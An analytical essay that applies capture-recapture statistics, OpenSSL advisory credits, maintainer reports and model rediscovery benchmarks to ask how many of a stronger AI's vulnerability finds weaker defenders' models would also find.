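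With flaws as frogs and two searchers as the two catches, the capture-recapture estimate is

total = *A* × *D* / *S*,

where *A* and *D* are the two sides' finds and *S* is the number they share. Rearranging gives *S*/*A* = *D*/total, which is the coverage formula for a program whose flaws are all equally hard to find.

Dividing by the wrong list is an easy mistake here too. Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count*, a blog post by one of the company's data scientists, gives an example in which internal engineers find 40 bugs, outsiders find 20, and four are the same. The post's formula gives 40 × 20/4 = 200 bugs, but its worked example gets 100 because it calculates the outsiders' detection rate as 4/20. The correct rate is 4/40, the share of the engineers' bugs that the outsiders also found.

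Uneven difficulty makes the method underestimate the total, because both searchers tend to find the same easy flaws, which raises the overlap. In the three-class example, the two human teams' results give 22.2 × 22.2/2.37, or about 208 flaws, when there are 1,000. The strong and weaker AIs' results give 608. The estimate nearly triples for the same software because the AIs can find flaws that the humans almost never find.

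Studies of software inspection found the same bias in real data. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compared several versions of the method on software documents and found that they tended to underestimate the number of defects, especially with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, reported the same tendency and proposed a correction based on experience. Most studies of vulnerability rediscovery measure the overlap between two searchers, which is the worst case for this method.

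Geer relays a 1993 suggestion by Vander Wiel and Votta to sort faults into groups that are about equally hard to find and estimate each group separately. Each group needs some faults that more than one person found. In the example, the formula gives the correct total for the easy class, since 15 × 15/2.25 = 100. It fails for the harder classes, where an estimate would be most useful. For medium flaws the expected number of matches is 0.12, so about nine times out of ten the two teams would have no finds in common and the formula would divide by zero.

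Searchers who avoid the areas others are searching find few of the same flaws, which causes the opposite error of making the pool look larger than it is. Epidemiologists who count patients across several databases face both problems. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of such studies, recommends at least three sources, because two aren't enough to tell whether they depend on each other. The equivalent for software would be three or more separate teams examining the same program, which Geer proposes as a first experiment.

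The method may not work at all for fuzzers. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and that fuzzing results do not meet the assumption of independence. Herr and colleagues had the first problem with the Chrome data, where they initially counted repeated crash reports as rediscoveries.

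### Sparse or plentiful

Geer's frog example came from a policy question. In *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, Schneier (2014) asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse, so that each fix removes one an attacker might use, or so plentiful that the United States and China will mostly find different ones.

Geer (2014), in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet*, a mailing-list post quoting his speech at that year's Black Hat security conference, said that removing one flaw from six is a real improvement, but removing one from six thousand has no detectable value. He believed flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all, at ten times any competing bid, and publish them. His plan relied on rediscovery. A seller who refused to deal with the Americans would have to sell quickly, because the flaw would lose its value if somebody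 else found it and sold it to them. Geer added that software written by machines might change his analysis, though he couldn't say in which direction.

Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but some were much easier to find than others. He argued that when one person finds a flaw, another probably soon will or recently has. Frequent rediscovery is consistent with a huge pool of flaws because the rediscoveries are concentrated among the easy ones. Differences in difficulty also weaken Rescorla's inference that rediscovery is rare when the pool is large, since he assumed all flaws are equally easy to find.

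In the three-class example both men are partly right. The 100 easy flaws are sparse, and ten human teams patching what they found would remove 80 of them, but only about 12 of the 600 deep flaws. How much patching helps depends on which flaws the attacker can find. The ten teams' fixes would cover 59 percent of the flaws another human team finds and 24 percent of those the strong AI finds.

We can't determine how many deep flaws there are from the overlap between human teams. If the example had 6,000 deep flaws instead of 600, each a tenth as likely for a human team to find, the teams would still find 22.2 flaws each and overlap by 10.7 percent. But if the two stronger AIs kept their detection probabilities of 0.3 and 0.02 for deep flaws, the strong one would find 2,139 flaws, the weaker one would find 335, and coverage would drop from 37 to 11 percent. Two analysts with identical human data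 could therefore disagree about the AIs' coverage by a factor of more than three, with no way to tell from the data which was right.

A falling overlap rate also doesn't show that flaws are plentiful. If vendors patch all 100 easy flaws, the two human teams would find an average of 7.2 flaws each, and their overlap would fall from 10.7 to 1.7 percent. The software would be safer, but a naive capture-recapture estimate of the remaining pool would rise from 208 to 424 flaws. Siegel and Moussouris's simulation showed roughly this effect, with much lower overlap for hardened software than for young software.

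AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that vulnerabilities are finite but still plentiful, "nowhere near the saturation point", because each more capable model exposes flaws that earlier ones could not find. AISLE sells security products and benefits if that is true. Its argument is still a reasonable reading of the formula, because a new model with a better chance at deep flaws raises *a* where an older defender's *d* is close to zero. The counterargument is that most flaws worth having may be easy or medium to find, and that defenders will soon have patched those. Testing which view is right requires running searchers strong enough to find deep flaws on the same code as weaker ones.

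## Checking against practice: how often people using AI report the same flaw

Since early 2026, large numbers of people have run AI models over the same open-source programs and sent the results to the developers who maintain them. These maintainers can see how often separate AI users report the same flaw, but most give impressions rather than counts. The main exception is OpenSSL, whose advisories name each finder and date each report.

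### The Linux kernel

Linux kernel developers take vulnerability reports on a private mailing list. Willy Tarreau, a developer who handles those reports, said in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted in April that the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That later rose to about ten a week, with bad AI-generated reports accounting for the increase. Since the start of 2026 it had been five to ten a day, and most of them were correct. He said duplicates were also arriving daily, which had never happened before. LWN's *Weekly Edition for April 16, 2026* reports that the security team had to bring in more maintainers.

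On 17 May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Linux Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* quotes his explanation that different people were finding the same things with the same tools. He also complained that people spent their time replying that a bug had been fixed a week or a month earlier. To maintainers, those reports are duplicates, but they aren't rediscoveries of a zero-day because the fix was already public. Nobody has said how many of the kernel's duplicates are of this kind, so the complaints can't be turned into a rediscovery rate.

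The kernel's reporting rules had changed by then. On 6 May, in the discussion of Tarreau's *Documentation* patch (2026), Torvalds argued that a bug found with more or less standard AI tools is by definition not secret. Two days later Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, said he would "violently agree", citing the number of duplicates in the previous two months. The new rules arrived with Linux 7.1, as Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reports, and they require anyone who finds a bug with AI help to treat it as public. Tarreau planned for such reports to go to the relevant maintainers and the public lists, and for any code that triggers the bug to go only to the maintainers. Bugs found without AI could still go to the private list. The stated reason is that several researchers using AI find the same bugs at about the same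 time, often on the same day.

### "Maybe a third" in Samba

Other projects also received duplicate reports. On 30 April Clemens Lang of Red Hat, a company that sells a version of Linux, wrote that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same issue within the embargo period. This is better evidence of rediscovery than the kernel's complaints, because nobody had published the flaws yet.

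Replying to Lang in the mailing-list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) wrote that "maybe a third of valid security bugs" in Samba were being reported more than once. Bagnall works on Samba, which lets Linux machines share files with Windows ones. He added that the invalid reports all seemed to be invalid in their own ways, which suggests that the models weren't all repeating one another's mistakes and that duplicates were concentrated on real flaws.

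Bagnall's figure of a third is well above the 10.8 to 21.9 percent that Herr and colleagues found for Chrome, Firefox and Android, but the comparison is rough. His figure is an impression, and he didn't say how long Samba's flaws stay open to second reports. The older rates also cover only flaws that vendors rated high or critical.

There are also many more reporters now, which alone could explain the gap. If four times as many people searched in the same way for the same length of time, Chrome's average of 0.114 duplicates per flaw would rise to 0.456. About 28 percent of flaws would then get a second report, based on a distribution fitted to the clustering in Chrome's records, or 37 percent (1 − e^(−0.456)) if all flaws were equally easy to find. A fourfold increase in searching would therefore produce roughly the one-third rate seen at Samba, even if AI users' searches were no more alike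 than those of earlier bug hunters.

### Counting OpenSSL's credits

Two OpenSSL advisories allow a better estimate. The 9 June advisory (OpenSSL, 2026) covers 18 vulnerabilities, and the 25 August advisory (Mraz, 2026) covers nine. Six of the 18 and four of the nine had at least two independent reporters. Together that is 10 of 27, or 37 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 22 to 56 percent. Three of the ten had three reporters and two had four.

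Counting reports instead of flaws gives a higher figure. OpenSSL received 44 separate reports of these 27 flaws, and 27 of those reports, or 61 percent, concerned a flaw that somebody else also reported.

Herr and colleagues had found duplicates for only 2 of 57 OpenSSL flaws from 2014 to 2016. Before anyone concludes that overlap has risen tenfold, the observation windows need checking. The older flaws may have stayed open for as little as seven days, while the median time from first report to publication in the 2026 advisories was 57 days. The dates show how much this matters:

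| Time since first report | Flaws with a second report | Share of 27 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 | 11% |
| 14 days | 6 | 22% |
| 30 days | 7 | 26% |
| Until the advisory | 10 | 37% |

If OpenSSL had fixed everything within a week, the 2026 rate would have been 11 percent (3 of 27). The difference between that and the earlier 2 of 57 could easily be chance. Much of the rise may therefore come from slower fixes, though fixes are presumably slower partly because there are so many reports.

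The 30-day row allows a fairer comparison with other software, because every flaw in it either stayed open for at least 30 days or already had its second report. Its rate is almost four times Chrome's old first-month rate of 6.9 percent and nearly twice Android's 13.9 percent. This is decent evidence of a real increase, although 27 flaws is a small sample and most are low-severity flaws, which the older Chrome and Android figures exclude.

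None of the ten flaws got two reports on the same day. The gaps between reports ranged from two to 49 days. The kernel developers' "often on the same day" doesn't describe OpenSSL, though it may be true of the kernel, where far more people look for flaws.

Two earlier cases had longer gaps than most of these. AISLE, whose AI system searches for vulnerabilities, reported a memory-reading flaw in OpenSSL on 6 January 2026. Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported the same flaw 63 days later, and OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits both. OpenSSL published the flaw on 7 April. If it had fixed the flaw within 60 days, it would have recorded only one finder. The January advisory, archived by Openwall, lists a second reporter for one of AISLE's finds, who reported it 33 days after the first.

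OpenSSL rarely says what tools a finder used, so some of the 27 flaws may have been found without AI. Two of the August reports came from a security firm working with OpenAI, and a researcher working with Anthropic and its Claude model reported June's only high-severity flaw. No one else reported that flaw in the 43 days before the fix.

### Volume without duplicate rates: curl, Chrome and Firefox

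curl, a data-transfer program with an estimated 30 billion installations, has been open about its reports but hasn't published a duplicate rate. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, wrote in May that he was spending almost all his days on security reports. In a passage that Willison quotes, he put the volume at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. By November he had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year and said that every report of the previous few months, hundreds of them, had involved AI.

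The curl maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and the posts published alongside it, Stenberg (2026) expected significantly more duplicates than usual once reporting reopened. A count of those duplicates would help test the effect of a longer observation window, since people who found the same flaw in July would all report it in August, but he did not give one afterwards.

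AISLE's curl results are weak evidence that AI systems find different flaws. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model couldn't find any more flaws in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* reports that AISLE's system found six within days. But AISLE was searching code that the other two tools had already been over, so it could only find flaws they had missed. If all three had started on the same untouched version, they might have shared many flaws. AISLE also sells the system and would have had little reason to write about a search that found nothing.

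The case does show that code can still have flaws when one strong model finds none. Curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of which was only the project's third of high severity since 2021. Then on 5 November Anthropic's scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg accepted five as vulnerabilities, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. His informed guess as a maintainer was that someone else would probably have found the same things if curl hadn't asked for the scan.

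Google reports in *Stronger with every update* (2026) that by March it had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, and that Chrome versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Google then changed its bounty to favour reports that add to what it finds internally, and its software now filters out duplicates automatically. The bounty change suggests that outsiders were sending many flaws Google had already found, but the post gives no duplicate rate. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Mozilla credited Mythos with 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release. Fixing that many flaws at once removes them before outsiders can report them, so it could lower the recorded duplicate rate even when overlap is high.

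### Why duplicates rose

More people searching would raise the duplicate rate on its own, as the Samba calculation shows. AI has also reduced the effort each search takes. LWN describes a method that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic presented in March, in which a short script goes through a program's files one at a time and asks the model to find a vulnerability in each. Someone who does this needs no knowledge of the code and has no reason to skip any of it. Human bug hunters tend to specialise or to move away from crowded programs, which limits the overlap between their findings. When many people run a whole-program search, each is much more likely to find any given easy flaw, so their findings overlap more, as those of two human teams would after a hundred times the effort.

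Torvalds attributed the duplicate reports to shared models and prompts. Two people who give the same model the same file and a similar instruction are running nearly the same search. Using similar models may also lead people to the same flaws. When Zhang and colleagues tested five agents on Android apps, the agents tended to find the same vulnerabilities at first, though three of them each found one that the others missed.

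Kroah-Hartman and Jeremy Stanley, a vulnerability coordinator for the cloud software OpenStack, suggested another explanation. They believe AI companies train on their users' prompts and results, so one person's discovery makes the next person's easier. If so, the later finds weren't independent. But this doesn't explain the quickest duplicates well, because three of OpenSSL's ten duplicate reports arrived within five days, and a company would normally need much longer to train a model on new data and release it.

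News of a flaw leads more people to search the same code. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces fixes, "an army of AI-using researchers" runs models over them to look for similar mistakes or incomplete repairs. AISLE describes a larger wave of reports after Stenberg wrote on 11 May that Mythos had found one vulnerability in curl. A later release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project.

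OpenSSL's advisories are consistent with attention following disclosures, though that attention doesn't always produce duplicate reports. All four of the August flaws with several reporters were in parts of the library where the June advisory had also listed flaws, namely its handling of certificate management messages, encrypted messages and the QUIC network protocol. So were three of the five August flaws with a single reporter.

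If duplicates come mostly from the number of searchers, a lone defender with one model should expect much less overlap than the maintainers see. If they come mostly from shared models, two parties running the same model would find many of the same flaws even if nobody else were searching. Telling these causes apart would require knowing which model and prompt each reporter used, and bug reports seldom include that.

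### Should embargoes be shorter?

An embargo protects users only while nobody else knows about the flaw, so the duplicates started an argument about whether embargoes still make sense. In April, Stanley (2026) asked in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* whether shorter embargoes would help. He was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could trivially find any flaw reported by an AI user, and to give up on secrecy for those flaws. In a follow-up, he said his projects already had a 90-day limit and their processes were "bursting at the seams". Coopersmith (2026), of Oracle, replied that the kernel's maintainers and the developers of three DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, seemed to agree with him.

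Others thought publishing reports would make things worse. One participant, whom Bachmeyer (2026) quotes in a reply, called it absurd because it puts volunteers under time pressure and helps attackers. Bagnall objected that language models make it easy to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, so it matters more than before that everyone can patch at once, which takes private coordination. He also thought the right policy might differ between projects, since his colleagues' workstations update curl automatically, while OpenStack upgrades seem to take some engineers a very long time to plan.

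OpenSSL's dates partly support both sides. At 14 days, 22 percent of the flaws already had a second reporter, so even a short embargo would often have covered a flaw that someone else knew about. But 17 of the 27 had only one reporter for the whole embargo, which lasted at least five weeks in every case. Publishing those on the first day would have told attackers about flaws that, as far as the reports show, only one party had found. The true number of other finders is higher, because attackers don't file reports, but the rule that an AI-found flaw is already public looks too strong for OpenSSL. The dates make a better case for shorter embargoes than for none. Some private lists already use short embargoes. On the list where Linux distributions prepare fixes, embargoes lasted about 12 to 14 days in early 2026, against a maximum of 14, according to Openwall's records.

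The curl project adopted a policy similar to the kernel's, but Stenberg says it did so entirely because of the volume of reports. Since 26 October it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. Over 90 percent of submissions in recent years were rated below high severity. Stenberg accepts that attackers get slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws.

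Both policies will make duplicates harder to count. Once a report is public, a second finder who checks the tracker has no reason to file another, and anyone who files later may have read the first. Recorded duplicates could fall sharply in 2027 even if AI users find the same flaws as often as before.

### Overlap between equals

Most of these reporters were probably using models of similar strength, because they were using commercially available ones. Their duplicate reports therefore measure how often similarly capable models find the same flaw. Torvalds stated this limitation when he proposed the kernel's rule, saying it applied to bugs found with ordinary tools and not to "magical special hardware and nation-state level efforts".

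An AI can find a far smaller share of what a stronger attacker finds than of what an equal finds. In the invented example with easy, medium and deep flaws, two copies of the much weaker AI would share 45 percent of their finds, but one copy would cover only 10 percent of what the strong AI finds. For the AI that is weaker by a smaller margin, the figures are 61 percent and 37 percent. Maintainers who received reports only from two copies of the much weaker AI would see many duplicates but no reports of the flaws that only the strong AI could find.

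There is a hint of this in OpenSSL's credits. Bhabani Sankar Das, a frequent reporter, has five flaws in the two advisories, and at least one other person also reported each of them. Gaynor, at Anthropic, has seven. Other people reported only two of those, both more than a month before he did, and nobody else reported the other five in the nearly eight weeks before the fix. If Gaynor's list stands in for a stronger attacker's, everyone else's reports together covered 29 percent of it, though with only seven flaws the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 64 percent. His list is a weak stand-in because OpenSSL doesn't say which models either man used (AISLE guessed that Gaynor's March report came from Mythos, which Anthropic had not yet announced), and Gaynor may have looked where fewer people were searching.

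Gaynor was the only person to report five of the flaws in the June advisory. If an attacker with a private model had found them instead, the advisory would have listed 13 flaws, six of them with several reporters, and the duplicate rate would have been 46 percent instead of 33.

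## Checking against tests: how many of a stronger model's finds weaker models recover

OpenSSL's credits and the maintainers' duplicate reports mostly show how often searchers of similar strength overlap. Researchers can measure defender coverage more directly by checking whether a weaker model finds the flaws a stronger model found in the same code. Outsiders could start doing this in April 2026, when Anthropic described some of the flaws Mythos Preview had found. Vendors had already fixed a few of them, so anyone could download the old code and compare a model's answer with the fix.

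Several groups ran such tests within weeks, and their results differed widely. One company reported that all eight of its models found a particular flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, while another reported that none of its five models correctly found the same flaw when they searched the whole file.

### Six flaws, with the file supplied

David and Gervais (2026) ran the most carefully documented test, in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. From Anthropic's public materials, they kept only flaws with an available old version of the software, a public fix and enough detail to judge whether a model had found the same flaw. That left six flaws, one each in the operating systems OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux, and three in FFmpeg, a program that processes video.

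The researchers gave the model the file containing each flaw (two files for FreeBSD) without saying what was wrong. The model could read and search the code, had up to 15 minutes and 30 tool calls, and submitted one finding per file. A second call to the same model checked the finding, and the researchers then compared it by hand with the public fix. Three models made three attempts at each flaw: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model labelled Claude Opus 4.7, and Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

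| Flaw | GPT-5.5 | "Claude Opus 4.7" | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD: missing length check | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg: memory used after release | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg: miscounted space | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg: clash with a reserved value | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| OpenBSD: error in tracking network data | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Linux: mismatched settings in locking code | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
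| Total | 5 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

GPT-5.5 also found the miscounting flaw once, while working on the other flaw in the same file. Its attempts together therefore recovered three of the six flaws, or 50 percent, but with so few flaws the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 88 percent. A single attempt recovered the assigned flaw 28 percent of the time.

The Claude results are weak evidence because the paper's identifier for the model belongs to Claude Opus 4. That identifier contains the date 14 May 2025, which makes the model almost a year older than Mythos Preview. The identifier for Kimi K2 also points to a preview version from July 2025. If both identifiers are right, only the GPT-5.5 results show how a weaker model of Mythos's own generation performs.

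A weaker model may do better on the thousands of other flaws that Mythos found, because Anthropic probably chose impressive examples for its announcement. Four of the six flaws tested match ones that Anthropic described, and GPT-5.5 found only one of those four. It found both of the others, which are in FFmpeg. David and Gervais inferred Mythos's role in those two from a general statement by Anthropic and from who wrote the fixes. Six flaws are too few to confirm this pattern.

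### Cheaper models that did find them

Within days of Anthropic's announcement, AISLE's founder, Fort, reported a very different result in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort showed eight mostly small, cheap models the function that contains the FreeBSD flaw, and all eight found the flaw. Only one fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw, which requires reasoning about how very large numbers wrap around.

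Kimi K2 found the FreeBSD flaw in Fort's test and came close on the OpenBSD one, but it found neither in David and Gervais's test. Their test used FreeBSD files totaling 2,946 lines and an OpenBSD file of 4,461 lines. Fort gave the model a single function, explained which input an attacker controls, and for the OpenBSD flaw hinted at the kind of arithmetic to consider. He calls his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

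A reader then suggested showing the models the repaired FreeBSD function. In a rerun with six models and three runs each, the models reported the flaw in every run on the vulnerable code, but they also reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Someone relying on those models would have received many false reports along with the real one.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a test that gave the models fewer hints. The company ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 three times each on flaws in five programs. The model first divided the relevant file into parts, and a separate agent then examined each part, with access to the rest of the code. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, in every run. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, but GPT-5.4 never did.

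Neither model fully recovered the FFmpeg flaw or one in wolfSSL, another cryptography library. The closest run on wolfSSL found the right code and a missing check, but it misidentified what should have been checked. A developer who fixed only the reported problem might have left the real one open, so Vidoc Security was right to score this as partial. By the company's count, Opus 4.6 exactly matched three of the five cases and GPT-5.4 matched two.

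### What supplying the location does

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) provides the cleanest evidence on location. The company, which sells code-scanning software, tried five models eight times each on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, showing them the whole file in one experiment and only the vulnerable function in the other. Given the whole FreeBSD file, the three flagship models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) named the right flaw as their main finding in 2 of 24 runs. Given only the function, they identified it in all 24.

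GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 also appear in other tests of the same two flaws, which makes it possible to hold the model fixed and vary the help:

| What the model received | GPT-5.4, FreeBSD | GPT-5.4, OpenBSD | Opus 4.6, FreeBSD | Opus 4.6, OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the vulnerable function | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The file, divided among many agents | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
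| The whole file, with a short prompt | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The top and bottom rows come from Semgrep and the middle row from Vidoc Security. For the OpenBSD function, the table counts only runs that gave all three parts of the explanation. Opus 4.6 gave at least two parts in every run, so a more lenient judge would have scored it much higher. In seven of the eight runs on the whole FreeBSD file, it reached the right function only after reporting something else.

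A defender benefits from a find only if it searches the right place, recognises the flaw there, and separates the report from false alarms. The chance of success is the product of the chances of these steps, and a test that supplies the location sets the first to 100 percent. Suppose a defender searches 60 percent of a program's files once, and its reviewers confirm half of the real flaws that the model reports. If GPT-5.4 recognises a flaw in a quarter of whole-file runs, as it did for FreeBSD, the chance of finding and confirming that flaw is 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent. In the function-only test, the same model's detection rate for this flaw was 100 percent.

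Tests that give a weaker model the location of a known flaw overstate overlap. The flaw is on the attacker's list because the attacker's search reached it, and a defender given the location can skip that search. Knowing that a flaw exists also helps. A model asked to find "the vulnerability" in a file has a reason to keep looking, while a real defender doesn't know which files contain one.

A rich defender can make up for this by searching everywhere. Vidoc Security's agents examined 42 parts of the FreeBSD file, so one of them was certain to look at the vulnerable function. The company spent less than $30 per file. At that rate, scanning the roughly 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel would cost up to about $1 million, and somebody would then have to check all the reports.

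Fort's *System Over Model* describes a cheaper version of the same idea, a scanner that writes a briefing on each file, searches the file for memory errors and checks every finding over several rounds. Six cheap models, including GPT-5.4, received the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, including all three of GPT-5.4's. On the repaired file, 17 of 18 runs correctly did not report the flaw. The better workflow therefore recovered much of what had been missed with Semgrep's short prompt, although Fort chose a file he knew contained a flaw. He gives no whole-file result for the harder OpenBSD flaw.

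He then scanned the entire kernel in ten hours. That scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the model tests together cost less than $100. Hundreds of candidate flaws survived the automatic checks, and he reviewed the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. Some were real and previously unknown. If 400 candidates survived, reviewers looked at 40 and the ranking were random, a real flaw among the candidates would have a one in ten chance of review. With a 72 percent detection rate, reviewers would see about 7 percent of the real flaws. Better ranking would raise that share, but the detection rate alone is a poor guide to how many flaws a defender will fix.

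The independent researcher clearbluejar ran into this problem in *System Over Model, Tested*, after running Fort's scanner on about 50 files with two small open models. Both models seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw. A rerun found it, but the real report was buried among false alarms.

Fort ran the simple scanner on 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had found earlier, and it reliably detected only a handful. In contrast, when the smallest of OpenAI's models found a new memory flaw in the FreeBSD kernel, he gave the same file to all six models, and they found the flaw in 17 of 19 runs. A flaw that a weak model has already found is probably easy to find, so that high rate doesn't measure how many of a stronger model's finds defenders could recover with weaker models.

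### What a few tries miss

Tests with few attempts have the opposite bias. If runs were independent, GPT-5.4's 25 percent success rate on the whole FreeBSD file would give it a 58 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three runs and a 94 percent chance in ten. With three attempts, David and Gervais can't distinguish a flaw that a model will never find from one that it finds in one run out of five. The model would miss the second kind in all three attempts about half the time, but would almost certainly find it within 20.

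David and Gervais's rules also left some finds unrecorded. Each run could submit only one finding, so a model that noticed several had to choose. They scored anything other than the assigned flaw as a miss, even if it was a real vulnerability. GPT-5.5 searched the FFmpeg file with two known flaws six times and reported one of the two in three of those runs. David and Gervais describe early commitment to a plausible alternative as the main cause of failure. A defender could partly remedy this by asking for every finding.

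Mythos had more freedom. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that its agents could run the program to test their suspicions. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and found the flaw in the benchmark and several dozen others. Anthropic told each agent to concentrate on a different file, so Mythos didn't try the file with the benchmark flaw a thousand times. The run that found the benchmark flaw cost under $50, compared with about $3.40 for each GPT-5.5 attempt.

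None of these tests reran Mythos on the same files, so they don't show how often it would find the same flaws again. In the invented example with easy, medium and deep flaws, a second search by the strong AI would find only 66 percent of the flaws found in its first. GPT-5.5's 50 percent should be compared with a figure like that, since some of its misses may be due to chance rather than lack of skill. A repeat search by the stronger model would be the most useful addition to such tests.

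### Searching Firefox twice

Having two models search the same program in turn avoids the problem of supplied locations, because neither is told where the flaws are. Anthropic first searched Firefox with Opus 4.6 in early 2026. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 vulnerabilities from two weeks of work, 14 of them high severity. The model scanned nearly 6,000 files, and the team submitted 112 reports, some of which turned out not to matter for security. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the announcement from Mozilla, Firefox's developer, that Firefox 150 fixed 271 more flaws after a search with an early version of Mythos Preview.

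No flaw can be on both lists, because Mozilla had already fixed the first batch. That doesn't mean that Mythos would have missed them. If it had searched the older version, it might have found all 22, some or none. Writing *D* for the earlier finds and *N* for the later ones, the most that the earlier search could have covered is

*D*/(*N* + *D*) = 22/(271 + 22) = 7.5 percent.

Counting only high-severity flaws gives almost the same ceiling. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of the 271 flaws as high-severity, so the ceiling is 14/194, or 7.2 percent.

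These ceilings apply to Anthropic's two-week search, and a more determined defender with Opus 4.6 could have found more flaws. Mozilla kept using Opus 4.6 in its own search system before it had access to Mythos, and found more flaws that are not counted in the 22. It fixed about 60 to 70 security bugs a month in February and March, or about 140 at most. Even if Opus had found all of them, the ceiling would be 140/411, or 34 percent.

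The later search also had better tools and probably more effort behind it. Mozilla attributes the increase to more capable models and to "dramatically improved" techniques for using them. By April its system was running many searches in parallel, each on a particular file, and removing duplicates automatically. Over 100 people contributed code to the fixes. Of April's 423 security fixes, about 308 came from Mythos and about 37 from other models in the same system. Mozilla doesn't say how much computing time each model received, so we can't tell from these counts how much of the difference is due to skill.

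Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash it could cause. Opus 4.6 reached the lowest grade in 150 to 175 cases and the next in about 100, while Mythos produced 595 crashes at those two grades. If Mythos had also found every Opus crash, Opus would have found 25 to 46 percent of Mythos's crashes, depending on whether the 150 to 175 cases include the other 100. That upper bound is several times the 7.5 percent from Firefox. Different software may explain some of the gap, but extra effort and better tools probably explain much of it.

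Mythos also took full control of ten programs in that experiment, and Opus of none. Opus may still have triggered some of those ten flaws and caused a milder crash, which would be enough for a developer to fix them. The gap in writing exploits was much larger than the gap in finding flaws. From the same set of Firefox flaws, Opus produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos produced 181. A defender can fix the flaws without matching the attacker at writing exploits.

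The successive searches of curl had the opposite result. Stenberg, curl's maintainer, wrote in May that Mythos had found one vulnerability there. AISLE alone had already been credited with five published curl flaws. If Mythos would have found all five in the older code, AISLE had already found five of Mythos's six, or 83 percent. The figure could be as low as zero if Mythos would have missed them all. Still, the single new find suggests that stronger models find less where weaker ones have searched hard, although other systems later found more flaws in curl.

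Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a June review of the public evidence, concluded that it was unclear how much the ability to find flaws had really improved, because spending on searches had surged at the same time. That seems right for Firefox. Attributing the rise from 22 to 271 to the model alone would make a defender with a weaker model look worse than it is.

### Newer models on the same targets

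Zhang and colleagues' test on Android apps is the best paired comparison of later models. Five agents attacked the same 13 apps under the same conditions and together exploited 19 distinct flaws. The agent with GPT-5.6-Sol found the most, 14. Each of the other four found fewer in total, which limits how many of those 14 it could have found.

| Defender's model | Flaws found | Lowest possible coverage of the 14 | Highest possible coverage |
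|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 57% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 36% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 29% | 64% |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 | 29% | 43% |

GPT-5.5 found 13 of the 19 flaws and GPT-5.6-Sol found 14, so they must share at least eight. All five agents found the same four flaws, so every pair shares at least four. The weakest model therefore found at least four of the strongest model's flaws, or about 29 percent, without being told where to look.

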